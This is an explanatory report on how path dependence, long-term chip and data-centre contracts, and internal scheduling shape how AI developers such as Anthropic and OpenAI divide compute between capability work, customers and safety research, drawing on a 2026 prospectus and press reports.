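# Path dependence in how AI developers allocate compute, staff and safety work

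## What path dependence means for an AI developer

An AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains its own leading AI models. Each developer has a limited amount of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run the models, which consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres. Each also has a limited number of employees with the skill to use it.

An AI developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and inference for customers. Capability research is work meant to make models more able, including training new ones. Safety research is work meant to make models less likely to cause harm. Inference means running a trained model. Some of these uses overlap. The team that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests considers this safety research, while the team that sells the model considers it product development. Researchers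 also run inference for their own experiments. But each hour on a chip can go to only one job, so the developer has to choose which jobs to run.

Path dependence is more complicated for staff than for chips, because researchers have training, interests and colleagues. In safety work, a developer accumulates tests, monitoring tools and training methods over time, and a tool that fits one training system may not fit the next.

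Path dependence means that earlier choices narrow later ones because leaving the established course has become expensive or difficult. The idea comes from economic history, and its best-known example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. At an AI developer, contracts, software, team structures and public promises from earlier years may hinder reallocation, which is moving compute, money or people from one use to another inside the organisation, even when the chief executive has the formal authority to order it. It is far from clear how much these obstacles matter.

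### Keyboards and increasing returns

Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when remote events, including accidents, have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was QWERTY, the standard keyboard layout. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, developed something close to it while rearranging his machine's keys to stop the typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took on manufacturing the machine in 1873. Sales were poor, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs that avoided jamming altogether were already appearing, and some had more sensible keyboards.

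David argues that touch typing locked in the Remington keyboard layout. The method appeared late in the 1880s and used that layout from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned the same layout. David names three conditions behind the lock-in. Typists' skills had to match their machines, which he calls technical interrelatedness. The cost of using the layout fell as more people adopted it. And typists could not easily undo their investment in training. By the 1890s manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply but typists could not retrain cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. By the same logic, a company with several things it could adjust would change the easiest one first, whether or not that one was causing the problem.

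Researchers still dispute whether the keyboard case shows any real inefficiency. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was close to optimal for the typewriters of its day, which jammed easily. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in his encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, accepts that the experiments favouring Dvorak were dubious but notes that the critics never answered David's account of how typing schools made QWERTY the standard.

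The keyboard is therefore weak evidence of waste, but the mechanism does not depend on it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) derives lock-in from a model in which people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. In the simple version that Puffert sets out, some people start with a preference for A and others for B. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone who prefers B gets a benefit of 10 + *b*/10 from B and 8 + *a*/10 from A. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, it is worth more even to people who prefer B, and everyone chooses it from then on. Which technology gets that lead depends on who happened to arrive early.

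A second version, in which everyone has the same tastes, produces a bad outcome. A's payoff is 10 + *a*/10 after *a* adoptions, and B's is 4 + 3*b*/10 after *b* adoptions. The first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A. Everyone after that does the same, so nobody adopts B. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen it.

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis objected that people can look ahead. If B will be much better, its owner can sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. If no such remedy is worth its cost, they argued, the supposedly inferior outcome is the best one available once all costs are counted. Puffert replies that the interesting cases involve imperfect foresight, where nobody knows at the time which option will end up with the higher payoff. Both points apply to an AI developer, though not equally. A company's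 management can coordinate its staff, whereas typewriter buyers had nobody to coordinate them. But the company has no comparable advantage in foresight, and a developer choosing a training system or a research direction may learn what the alternative was worth only after years of building on its choice.

### Lock-in inside an organisation

David and Arthur wrote about markets. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, applied the idea to organisations and defined it more narrowly, partly because they thought management scholars were using the term for anything with a past. Their account has three phases.

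In the preformation phase the organisation has wide but never complete freedom to choose, since its existing rules and culture already favour some options. It makes a choice, which may be small or may be a deliberate strategy, and nobody can yet tell what it will lead to. The formation phase begins if that choice sets off a self-reinforcing process, in which doing more of something raises the benefit of doing still more of it. Options narrow, and the original choice becomes harder to reverse. In the lock-in phase one pattern dominates. People can still vary how they carry it out, within what the three scholars describe as a corridor, but they can no longer adopt a better alternative when one appears.

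Four mechanisms can drive the middle phase, and it is easy to imagine each of them at an AI developer:

- **Coordination:** a shared rule saves more effort the more people follow it. If every team writes its experiments for the same software, a team that uses something else loses the help of all the others.
- **Complementarity:** some things are worth more together than apart, such as a training system, the tools that feed it data and the engineers who know both.
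- **Learning:** the twentieth training run on a familiar system should go better than the first, while a new system starts without that experience.
- **Adaptive expectations:** people back what they expect others to back. Researchers who think that the next large model will get most of the resources have a reason to ask for a place on that team, and their arrival strengthens its claim.

For a long time these pressures are the reason the organisation does well. They become harmful when circumstances change and the organisation cannot adapt. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020), a later reply to critics, stresses that path dependence is more the exception than the rule.

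Their standard of proof is high. Someone who claims that an organisation is path-dependent has to show that it persists with one pattern and is unable to pursue a superior alternative. They also have to identify the self-reinforcing mechanism, without which the claim fails, and look for the event that started the process. All of this is hard to establish about a private company from outside.

Management's authority ought to make escape easier than it was for typists, and Sydow and colleagues partly agree. How much an order can change depends on what holds the old practice in place. Where it is coordination, people will switch if they are confident that everyone else is switching too, and a clear instruction can give them some of that confidence. Where it is learning, change is harder, because skill on the old system does not transfer easily and the new one may need a subsidy until its users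 catch up. If a developer ordered a hundred engineers onto an unfamiliar safety problem, they could start at once but would take some time to become fully useful.

### Structural inertia

Organisations also tend to change more slowly than their surroundings because their routines and structures resist change. Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the standard account of this tendency, called structural inertia, in 1984. As Sydow and colleagues summarise their argument, customers, investors and regulators want reliable performance and someone who can account for it. Reliability requires routines, which are hard to change. Organisations without routines tend to fail, so those that survive are disproportionately the inert ones. The same stability can later cause them to fail if their environment changes.

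*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) derives a theorem that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organisations. The effect is stronger where organisations are more intricate and the connections within them are harder to see, which plausibly describes large AI developers. But the theorem follows from assumptions about a population, and there are few leading AI developers, so it gives a reason to look for inertia in them but doesn't estimate how much there is.

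Inertia and path dependence have different causes. Every organisation needs some stability, and on this theory every organisation acquires some inertia as it grows and ages, even without a feedback loop or triggering accident. A slow approvals process at a developer would be inertia, while a training system that becomes harder to replace with every tool engineers add to it would be path dependence. The distinction matters when a developer is deciding whether to delay a change, because an inert routine will be roughly as hard to change next year, but the training system will be harder to replace.

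### Sunk cost and switching cost

Sunk costs and switching costs get mixed up in arguments about why a company stays on its course. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. A switching cost is the further money or effort needed to change course.

Suppose that a developer has spent $80m on a project that will cost another $30m to finish and will then return $35m. A rival project would also cost $30m but would return $45m. The $80m is gone whichever project the developer picks, so it isn't a reason to finish the first one. From today, finishing the first project gains $5m and starting the rival gains $15m, so the developer should switch.

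Now suppose switching costs $20m, because staff must learn new methods, engineers must rewrite software and chips will stand idle in the meantime. The rival project then loses $5m, and staying is better by $10m. The two choices are equally good when switching costs $10m, the difference between the two gains. If the returns arrive over several years, the comparison must use their present value, discounted for the delay.

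The $80m did affect the decision indirectly, since it is presumably why the first project needs only $30m more. Past spending can leave behind something useful, which belongs in the calculation. Puffert describes the same effect with old machinery, which a firm may sensibly keep because running it costs less than buying and running a replacement. He calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, and it lasts only as long as the machine does.

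Sydow and colleagues also insist that past investment alone does not count as path dependence, because otherwise every investment would create it. Whether managers actually ignore sunk costs is a separate question, to be tested by experiment.

### Unable, unwilling or under pressure

There are at least three possible reasons why a developer does not reallocate resources, for instance when it calls safety research urgent but gives it the same share of compute as before. It may be effectively unable to switch because the losses would outweigh the gains. It may be unwilling because it ranks other things higher. Or it may be under outside pressure, if it expects that switching would lead competitors to take its customers or investors to withdraw their support.

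We can distinguish these cases, which look identical from outside, by asking what the developer would do if the obstacle disappeared. The project example can be adapted to show each case. In every version, staying gains $5m and the rival project still costs $30m to complete.

| Why the developer stays | Value it puts on the rival project | Switching cost | Expected loss from others' reactions | Net result of moving |
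|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | $45m | $20m | none | −$5m |
| Unwilling | $33m | none | none | $3m |
| Under pressure | $45m | none | $12m | $3m |

In the top row, the developer would move if there were no switching cost. In the middle row, the developer prefers to stay even though moving is free. In the bottom row, the developer would move if its competitors and investors did not react, or if its competitors had to make the same move at the same time. Lowering the switching cost or timing the switch better therefore helps a developer that is unable to move, but not one that is unwilling.

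Only the top row is path dependence in the strict sense, and not every case in it qualifies. A costly contract with a fixed end date can leave a developer unable to move for a few years, but it would fail the test that Sydow and colleagues set unless something made leaving harder over time. Their definition is wider in another respect, because it allows a lock-in to consist of beliefs or norms as well as resources, and so would cover some cases of unwillingness. Separating inability from unwillingness is more useful here, because a company may say "we cannot" when it means "we would rather not", and evidence about its costs can help to check that claim.

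Whether a developer is "unable" to switch also depends on how much it values the alternative. Suppose the rival project in the top row were safety research worth $70m to society as a whole. Moving to it would gain $20m after the switching cost, but the company counts only $45m of the $70m benefit, so it stays. The switching cost is real, but a company with other priorities would pay it.

Earlier choices can create the other two conditions as well. A developer that raises money on a forecast of fast growth attracts investors who expect fast growth, so its own decision leads to the pressure they later put on it. Past choices can also shape priorities. A 1996 study by Robert Burgelman and Andrew Grove, who was running Intel at the time, found that the company was slow to leave the memory-chip business partly because its top managers were emotionally attached to it.

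## Long-term contracts for chips and data centres

Compute contracts are easier to measure than most other possible sources of path dependence because they specify amounts and dates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It had to describe its main contracts in a prospectus, which it filed with US regulators on 26 October. By 2 November, when it amended the prospectus, it had signed purchase contracts and leases worth $895.4bn, nearly all for chips and data centres. The news site Infobae reported that this was almost seven times its cash and short-term investments.

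### How a developer obtains compute

Nobody can buy this much compute at short notice, because someone has to find a site with enough electricity, put up the building, and order and install the chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In August 2026, for example, it signed a contract with Nscale, a two-year-old London company, for Nvidia chips that start to come online late in 2027, according to TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Anthropic pays as the capacity arrives, so its bill for any quarter depends largely on forecasts its managers made more than a year earlier. It pays for chips it doesn't need if those forecasts were too high, and has to buy more at short notice, usually at a higher price, if they were too low.

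Anthropic buys capacity from the big cloud companies under minimum purchase commitments, so it must pay a set amount even if it uses less. Its contract with Amazon runs from May 2026 to April 2036 and has a total minimum of $110bn. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

Anthropic also leases machines directly. Most of these leases involve Broadcom, which produces Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips specialised for AI. They run for five years and total about $161.2bn in rent before interest. Neither side can cancel them except in a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus.

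A developer with a lease does not have to find the purchase price of the machines, but somebody does. Often outside lenders put up the money and the supplier promises to cover part of their losses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows one such deal, for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the systems for five years.
2. A company that exists only for this deal, AI XPV Platform, arranges to borrow $34.5bn from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages.
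3. That company draws the money in about 16 stages, buys the machines as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for a sale of the machines. It then covers remaining losses on $30bn of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29bn.

The largest group of lenders with Broadcom's support receives 5.75% interest. The lenders of the last $4.5bn, who don't have that support, receive 8.5%. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-percentage-point gap as an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to lenders, because the unsupported lenders are also repaid last.

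Fixed rent makes this financing possible. A lease that Anthropic could end at three months' notice would be poor security for a loan of several years, so Anthropic gives up the right to leave early and in return gets equipment it would otherwise have to buy. Data centres are financed in the same way. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2bn to build data centres for Anthropic, which will lease the capacity through an operator called Fluidstack, and Google promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Fluidstack's initial lease at one of the sites, Lake Mariner, lasts ten years, twice as long as the chip leases.

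### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

The table lists Anthropic's largest named suppliers. The terms come mostly from Tom's Hardware's reading of the October prospectus. Google's minimum is the higher figure in the November amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Only on default |
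| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Microsoft's breach, or for capacity it has not delivered |
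| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | Into 2033 | Nscale's breach, late delivery or poor availability |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | Into 2034 | Lambda's breach or late delivery; either side can end $34.9bn of it if Lambda does not secure its building in time |

SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, offers much looser terms than the other suppliers. Under the original agreement in May 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25bn a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The two companies then enlarged the deal. Anthropic expects SpaceX to have delivered everything in December 2026 and to pay it about $3.1bn a month from then, according to the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

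If Anthropic decided in mid-2027 that it needed far less compute, it could leave the SpaceX agreement for about three months' fees, or $9.3bn, but it would still be committed to almost all of the $110bn minimum with Amazon. However, SpaceX can also give notice, and it owns a competitor, so Anthropic can't rely on that capacity as much as on Amazon's.

Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest deals would cost Anthropic an average of $103bn a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. SpaceX accounts for $37bn of that at its full monthly rate. Ending the SpaceX deal could cut the yearly cost by more than a third within months, though Anthropic would also lose the compute.

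### How much of the $895bn is firm

Of the $895.4bn total, about $213.8bn is subject to termination rights or to conditions that the parties have yet to meet, such as financing, a building or a regulator's approval. That leaves $681.6bn, or 76%.

Anthropic can choose to end only part of the 24% that isn't already fixed. The SpaceX agreement, which it can end, could account for more than half of the $213.8bn. Other parts will become firm without any further decision by Anthropic if the supplier meets its conditions. Nscale disclosed on 12 November that it did not yet have binding commitments for the financing its contracts with Anthropic require, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*. If Nscale finds the money and delivers on time, Anthropic has to pay.

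However, some of the $681.6bn may never fall due. Suppliers must deliver before they can collect, and Microsoft has told investors that some of the chip capacity it rents from others is running late. The parties could also renegotiate. Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100bn at the share sale price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If Anthropic were close to failure, Amazon could lose about as much on its shares as it would by forgiving the entire minimum, which gives it a good reason to soften the terms. So far nobody has had to test this, and the amendments that Anthropic has disclosed made its contracts larger.

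Anthropic owes $69.8bn in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and about $447.5bn by the end of 2030. The second figure probably includes the first, which would leave $377.7bn for the 39 months from October 2027, or about $116bn a year. The remaining $448bn or so is due between 2031 and 2045, an average of about $30bn a year. The contracts already signed will therefore constrain Anthropic most in the late 2020s and much less after that, unless it signs new ones.

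Anthropic will almost certainly sign new long-term contracts. It amended the prospectus again on 10 November, and the total had already reached $900.9bn, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That total excludes a further $125bn to $150bn of Google's chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, which would bring it above $1tn.

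Press reports earlier in the autumn gave smaller totals, partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and partly because the totals covered different things. Reuters' September figure of $518bn is the easiest to reconstruct. It covers six partners: Google ($111.1bn), Amazon ($110bn), Microsoft ($31.4bn), Broadcom ($161.2bn), SpaceX's xAI (up to $84.5bn) and the chip company AMD (about $20bn). The first four make up 80% of the total, which matches the share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The figure excludes Nscale and Lambda, and the Microsoft and SpaceX deals later grew.

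The other common figure, $417bn, is less clear. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, UA.News' summary of a Fortune article, dates it to 31 December 2025. But Anthropic signed its large deals with Google and Amazon in the spring of 2026, and Tom's Hardware puts its minimum purchase commitments at only about $55bn at the end of 2025. The $55bn excludes leases, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. The headline's $567bn includes the upper estimate for Google's future chips, which the $895.4bn leaves out.

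### Chips that other companies may not want

The burden of a long contract depends partly on whether anyone else would take the equipment. A developer that wanted less compute could in principle hand its machines over to another company willing to pay the same rent, and lose little. It would bear the whole cost if nobody else could use them.

Google's TPUs carry a higher risk here than Nvidia's chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, another summary of Fortune's reporting, reports that Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said TPUs would be harder to lease again because Google designed them for a narrower group of users. Lenders have protected themselves against this risk. In a $63bn deal that Anthropic's suppliers announced on 26 October, Broadcom promised to make up the difference if the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still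 outstanding. If Anthropic defaulted with $40bn outstanding and the machines sold for $20bn, Broadcom would pay $9bn to bring the total to $29bn, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11bn unless they recovered it elsewhere. Broadcom could have to pay up to $43bn.

These guarantees protect the lenders but do not release Anthropic from its rent. They show that people with money at stake think resale prices could be low.

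Demand for Nvidia capacity has so far been strong enough that when one company gives up a site, another can take it. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia site in March 2026 but withdrew during the summer, and Anthropic took its place. But a letter of intent is much less binding than a contract, and a developer that wanted to shed capacity in a slump might find all its competitors doing the same.

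Long contracts also commit developers to a type of machine early. In August 2026 Anthropic chose the Nvidia system that Nscale will install, and Anthropic will be paying for it into 2033. Anthropic limits the risk of choosing badly by spreading its orders across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also written software that distributes jobs among them, so a chip that turns out to be poorly suited to one kind of work can be used for another.

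None of this obviously favours capability research over safety research, since both can use any of these chips. A poor fit matters more if a developer wants to use less compute overall, for instance because it has decided to train new models more slowly.

### How fixed payments affect the use of compute

The contracts fix how much Anthropic must pay, but the reported terms don't restrict how it uses the chips. Anthropic pays Amazon $110bn whether it uses them to serve customers, train new models or test existing ones for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all its work, so under these contracts management decides how to divide it.

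Long-term contracts make safety research cheaper in one respect. Anthropic saves nothing by leaving a chip idle if it has already committed to paying for it, so the cost of an experiment is the value of the chip's next best use. Suppose Anthropic must pay at least $100m a month for a block of chips, whether or not it uses them. If customers are waiting and would pay $150m for what the chips produce, lending them to safety researchers for a month costs the company $150m in lost sales. If no customer is waiting and no other team needs the chips, the loan costs almost nothing extra.

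The contracts indirectly influence how compute is used, because the company has to find the $100m. Usage-based sales brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Observer reported, and those customers can cut their spending much faster than Anthropic can cut its own. Jeremy Kahn made this contrast the headline of his Fortune article, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026). Anthropic warned investors that slow growth could strain its finances and make it more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Managers worried about the next payment would presumably prefer work that brings in money soon over safety research, much of which does not.

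Anthropic's cash suggests that this pressure is currently weak. At the end of September the company had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8bn. Sean calculated that these together covered the next year's payments 2.1 times. According to the newsletter thezvi, the company still had $131bn of the $141bn it had raised from investors.

Anthropic (2026) then announced that it was selling 956 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $79.4bn before fees, and business partners bought another $26bn. Adding both to the September balance gives about $237bn, which would cover the contracts until early 2029 if the company had no revenue and no other expenses. A company in this position can afford to give up some revenue for the sake of safety research, at least for a year or two.

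If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at its third-quarter pace, the payments due between late 2027 and 2030, which average $116bn a year, would be about 1.7 times its revenue, before staff and other costs. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to make a profit within a quarter or two and then start slipping back into losses. Managers deciding how to use a chip today are therefore under less pressure from this year's bill than from what they think they must earn by 2029.

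Anthropic's purchases in the third quarter of 2026 fit poorly with the argument that fixed payments drive the use of compute. Demand exceeded its contracted capacity, so it bought $5bn of compute on short terms, at prices well above those in its long contracts. That sum equals about half of its $9.86bn compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567m in the third.

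Anthropic wanted more compute that quarter than its contracts obliged it to buy, so it didn't need to find uses for chips it had to pay for anyway, and the minimums were probably irrelevant to its decisions. Safety researchers had to compete with customers for chips, but they would have had to do so even if Anthropic had rented every chip by the day. If they received too little compute, it was because managers ranked other uses higher, not because of the contracts.

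The same purchases show that a developer can get extra compute quickly if it pays enough. Anthropic did this to serve customers and could have done the same for safety research.

Fixed payments have not driven Anthropic to sell every hour of compute it can, which also counts against a simple version of the argument. Less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, even though it had more demand than it could meet. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. The research is still under commercial pressure, because Anthropic expects to earn its 2028 revenue from better models.

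Some of Anthropic's financing is tied more directly to revenue than its supply contracts are. Anthropic can pay part of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42bn of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would cost an extra $1.7bn a year on the full $42bn. Broadcom could also convert at 85% of the market price, so $1bn of notes would buy shares worth about $1.18bn, at the expense of the other shareholders. These penalties are modest beside the main payments, but they make a shortfall in revenue more expensive. Amazon's financing offers up to $15bn in instalments that depend instead on how much computing capacity Anthropic has brought into use. Anthropic told investors that money from the share sale could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources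 of funds.

Pressure for revenue threatens some kinds of safety research more than others. Lucas Wyland Walter, a co-founder of two software companies, told Observer that businesses need AI systems they can trust and that unsafe results can cost customers a lot of money. On that view, a developer short of money would still pay for work that makes its products reliable. Research that no customer would notice is at greater risk of being cut, such as looking for problems that might appear only in much more capable models.

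The lending market behind these contracts may reinforce itself, although contracts with end dates are not path dependence in the strict sense. Each deal creates a record of payments and a group of investors who understand the business, and Epoch AI expects this to make later deals larger and cheaper if the early ones go well. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe their $35bn transaction as the start of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028. Cheaper finance makes it easier to buy more compute, which supports more revenue and then more borrowing. This cycle would keep a developer growing, and paying for its growth, but would not determine how much of the compute goes to safety.

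### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's exit rights are harder to examine than Anthropic's because OpenAI has no public prospectus. It filed for a share sale confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the sale would not happen in 2026.

In the spring of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle reported about $2tn of signed business they had yet to deliver, roughly half of it from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Anthropic's deals with Google and Amazon came to about $300bn. That leaves roughly $700bn for OpenAI, though this estimate is uncertain because the four companies may not have counted every deal in full. OpenAI's share would include a $300bn contract with Oracle and a $100bn increase in its commitment to Amazon.

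This sum excludes Stargate, OpenAI's $500bn infrastructure plan, because OpenAI expects to share the cost with Oracle and the investment companies SoftBank and MGX, and because some of the spending may overlap with the Oracle contract.

OpenAI planned to spend about $45bn on servers in 2026 and about $180bn in 2029. Anthropic's signed contracts average $116bn a year over roughly the same period. Both companies' plans assumed that revenue would grow 20- to 30-fold by 2029, so OpenAI has at least as much reason as Anthropic to favour work that sells. Some investors seem to have doubted these forecasts. Oracle's shares fell by 45% in the months after it announced its contract with OpenAI, although other factors may have contributed.

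## How compute is divided, and how fast the division can change

Anthropic's contracts commit it to paying for chips years ahead, but its managers can change what the chips are used for from one week to the next. A developer could in principle double the compute for safety research without signing a new contract, as long as the work suits the available machines and the executives who allocate compute want the change.

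### How a job gets its chips

In a shared pool like Anthropic's, a team generally has an allowance of chip time and a priority level rather than its own chips. Scheduling software starts the team's jobs as machines become free, and managers can shift compute between teams by changing the allowances. If each team had its own machines, larger teams couldn't crowd out a small one, but the small team's chips would sit idle whenever it had nothing to run.

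Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute among training, research and customers, as Tom's Hardware points out. More is known about OpenAI, where researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times article that draws on ten current and former employees. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, helps decide which ideas get compute. He has to rank about 300 projects in a lab of about 500 people, according to the notes to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with him.

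Executives can stop a project by denying it enough compute, even if they never cancel it. Over several months, OpenAI's leaders often refused requests for compute from researchers who did not work on large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT, or granted too little to test an idea properly. A small grant can be almost as bad as a refusal. Suppose a new method shows its advantage only in a model that needs 1,000 chips for a month. With 100 chips, the researcher can run only a smaller, inconclusive test, and goes into the next round of allocation with no results to point to. Meanwhile, a project with good early results gets more compute and produces more results. This fits Sydow and colleagues' description of a self-reinforcing process, although one large grant might be enough to break it.

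Safety researchers depend on the same approvals. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's executives declined compute requests from a safety team that the company had publicly promised 20% of its compute.

Some compute is allocated in much smaller amounts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day on AI agents that write code and help run experiments, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures are based on the prices that outside customers pay, so the cost to OpenAI is presumably lower. An executive who can rank 300 projects can hardly rank every request to an agent, so managing this use probably requires general limits. Anthropic has discussed capping the share of compute available to research agents and reserving some for safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic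 Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

### Which work can move between chips

Inference is the easiest work to move between chips, because each request is separate and copies of a finished model on different groups of chips can do the same job. Once engineers have written and tested a version for each type of chip, software can send the next request wherever there is room. Much safety testing is inference, since it consists of running a model through many tasks and examining what it does. Small experiments are also fairly easy to move.

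A large pretraining run is much harder to move. Thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and are normally all of one type. Ten thousand spare chips spread across five sites are a poor substitute for ten thousand in one building. Engineers also tune the code closely to the chip, so switching types midway would require them to rewrite parts of it and check that small numerical differences did not spoil the model.

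Stopping a training run is much easier than moving it. The software saves the model's state at intervals, so a team that stops loses only the work since the last save, plus the delay. The developer could use the chips for something else almost at once.

Reinforcement learning falls somewhere in between. The model's attempts at its tasks are inference and can run on different chips from those that update the model. But an agent learning to write software also needs somewhere to run its code, such as isolated virtual machines, and engineers may have to rebuild that environment for a new site.

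Safety research can also be hard to move to different chips. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model and need access to them as well as to the model's answers. Tools they wrote for one chip's software may not work with another's, so a grant of unfamiliar chips could be less useful to them than it appears.

Security rules can also restrict which chips a job may use. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, one of its newest models, might have critical cyberattack abilities, and from then on staff could run it only in research environments with higher security. In a group of reinforcement-learning jobs that OpenAI reported on, the allocation of GPUs (graphics processing units) to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

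Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs in this group before the week and about a tenth after it. Roughly 13% of the GPUs moved to other models, and only about 2% dropped out of the count. The shift took days, which is the clearest measurement of how fast a developer can reallocate compute.

However, the chips went to the most readily available work, which was more training and experiments on other models. OpenAI itself concluded that compute under a new restriction will naturally flow to other uses within research. A rule that stops one project therefore does little for safety research unless somebody also assigns the chips to that research.

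### Anthropic's shares by use

Tom's Hardware used Anthropic's prospectus to estimate how the company divides its spending on compute. It calculated upper limits for serving customers and for free access to Claude, and treated the remainder as a lower limit for everything else.

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
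| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn (5%) | $0.64bn (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn (51%) | $5.93bn (66%) |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |

The division changed a great deal in a year, although spending did not fall in any category. Spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold and accounted for about 71% of the extra $6.6bn. Spending on compute for paying customers more than doubled, but because it grew more slowly, its share fell by 17 percentage points.

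Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1bn on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7bn. That is about 42%, but the total includes salaries and other costs, so the figure is not comparable with a share of compute.

The prospectus figures don't separate safety research from the rest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, estimates that about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work in the week from 13 to 20 July. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), that category included interpretability, tests of models' behaviour and work on alignment, which means getting models to act as people intend.

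Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, so the company described its 6% figure for safety as conservative. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably might well have counted as capability work. The share of compute that helps safety is therefore above 6%, but we can't tell from the rule how far above.

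A single week is also a small sample. Suppose safety researchers use 6 of a developer's 100 chips, and then a large pretraining run adds 50 chips to the total. Their share falls from 6% to 4%, although they still use 6 chips.

If safety work's July share of research compute, 6%, also applied throughout the first half of 2026, and research made up about two-thirds of compute spending, then safety work received about 4% of the total, or very roughly $360m in six months. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the two-thirds includes internal uses of Claude unrelated to research.

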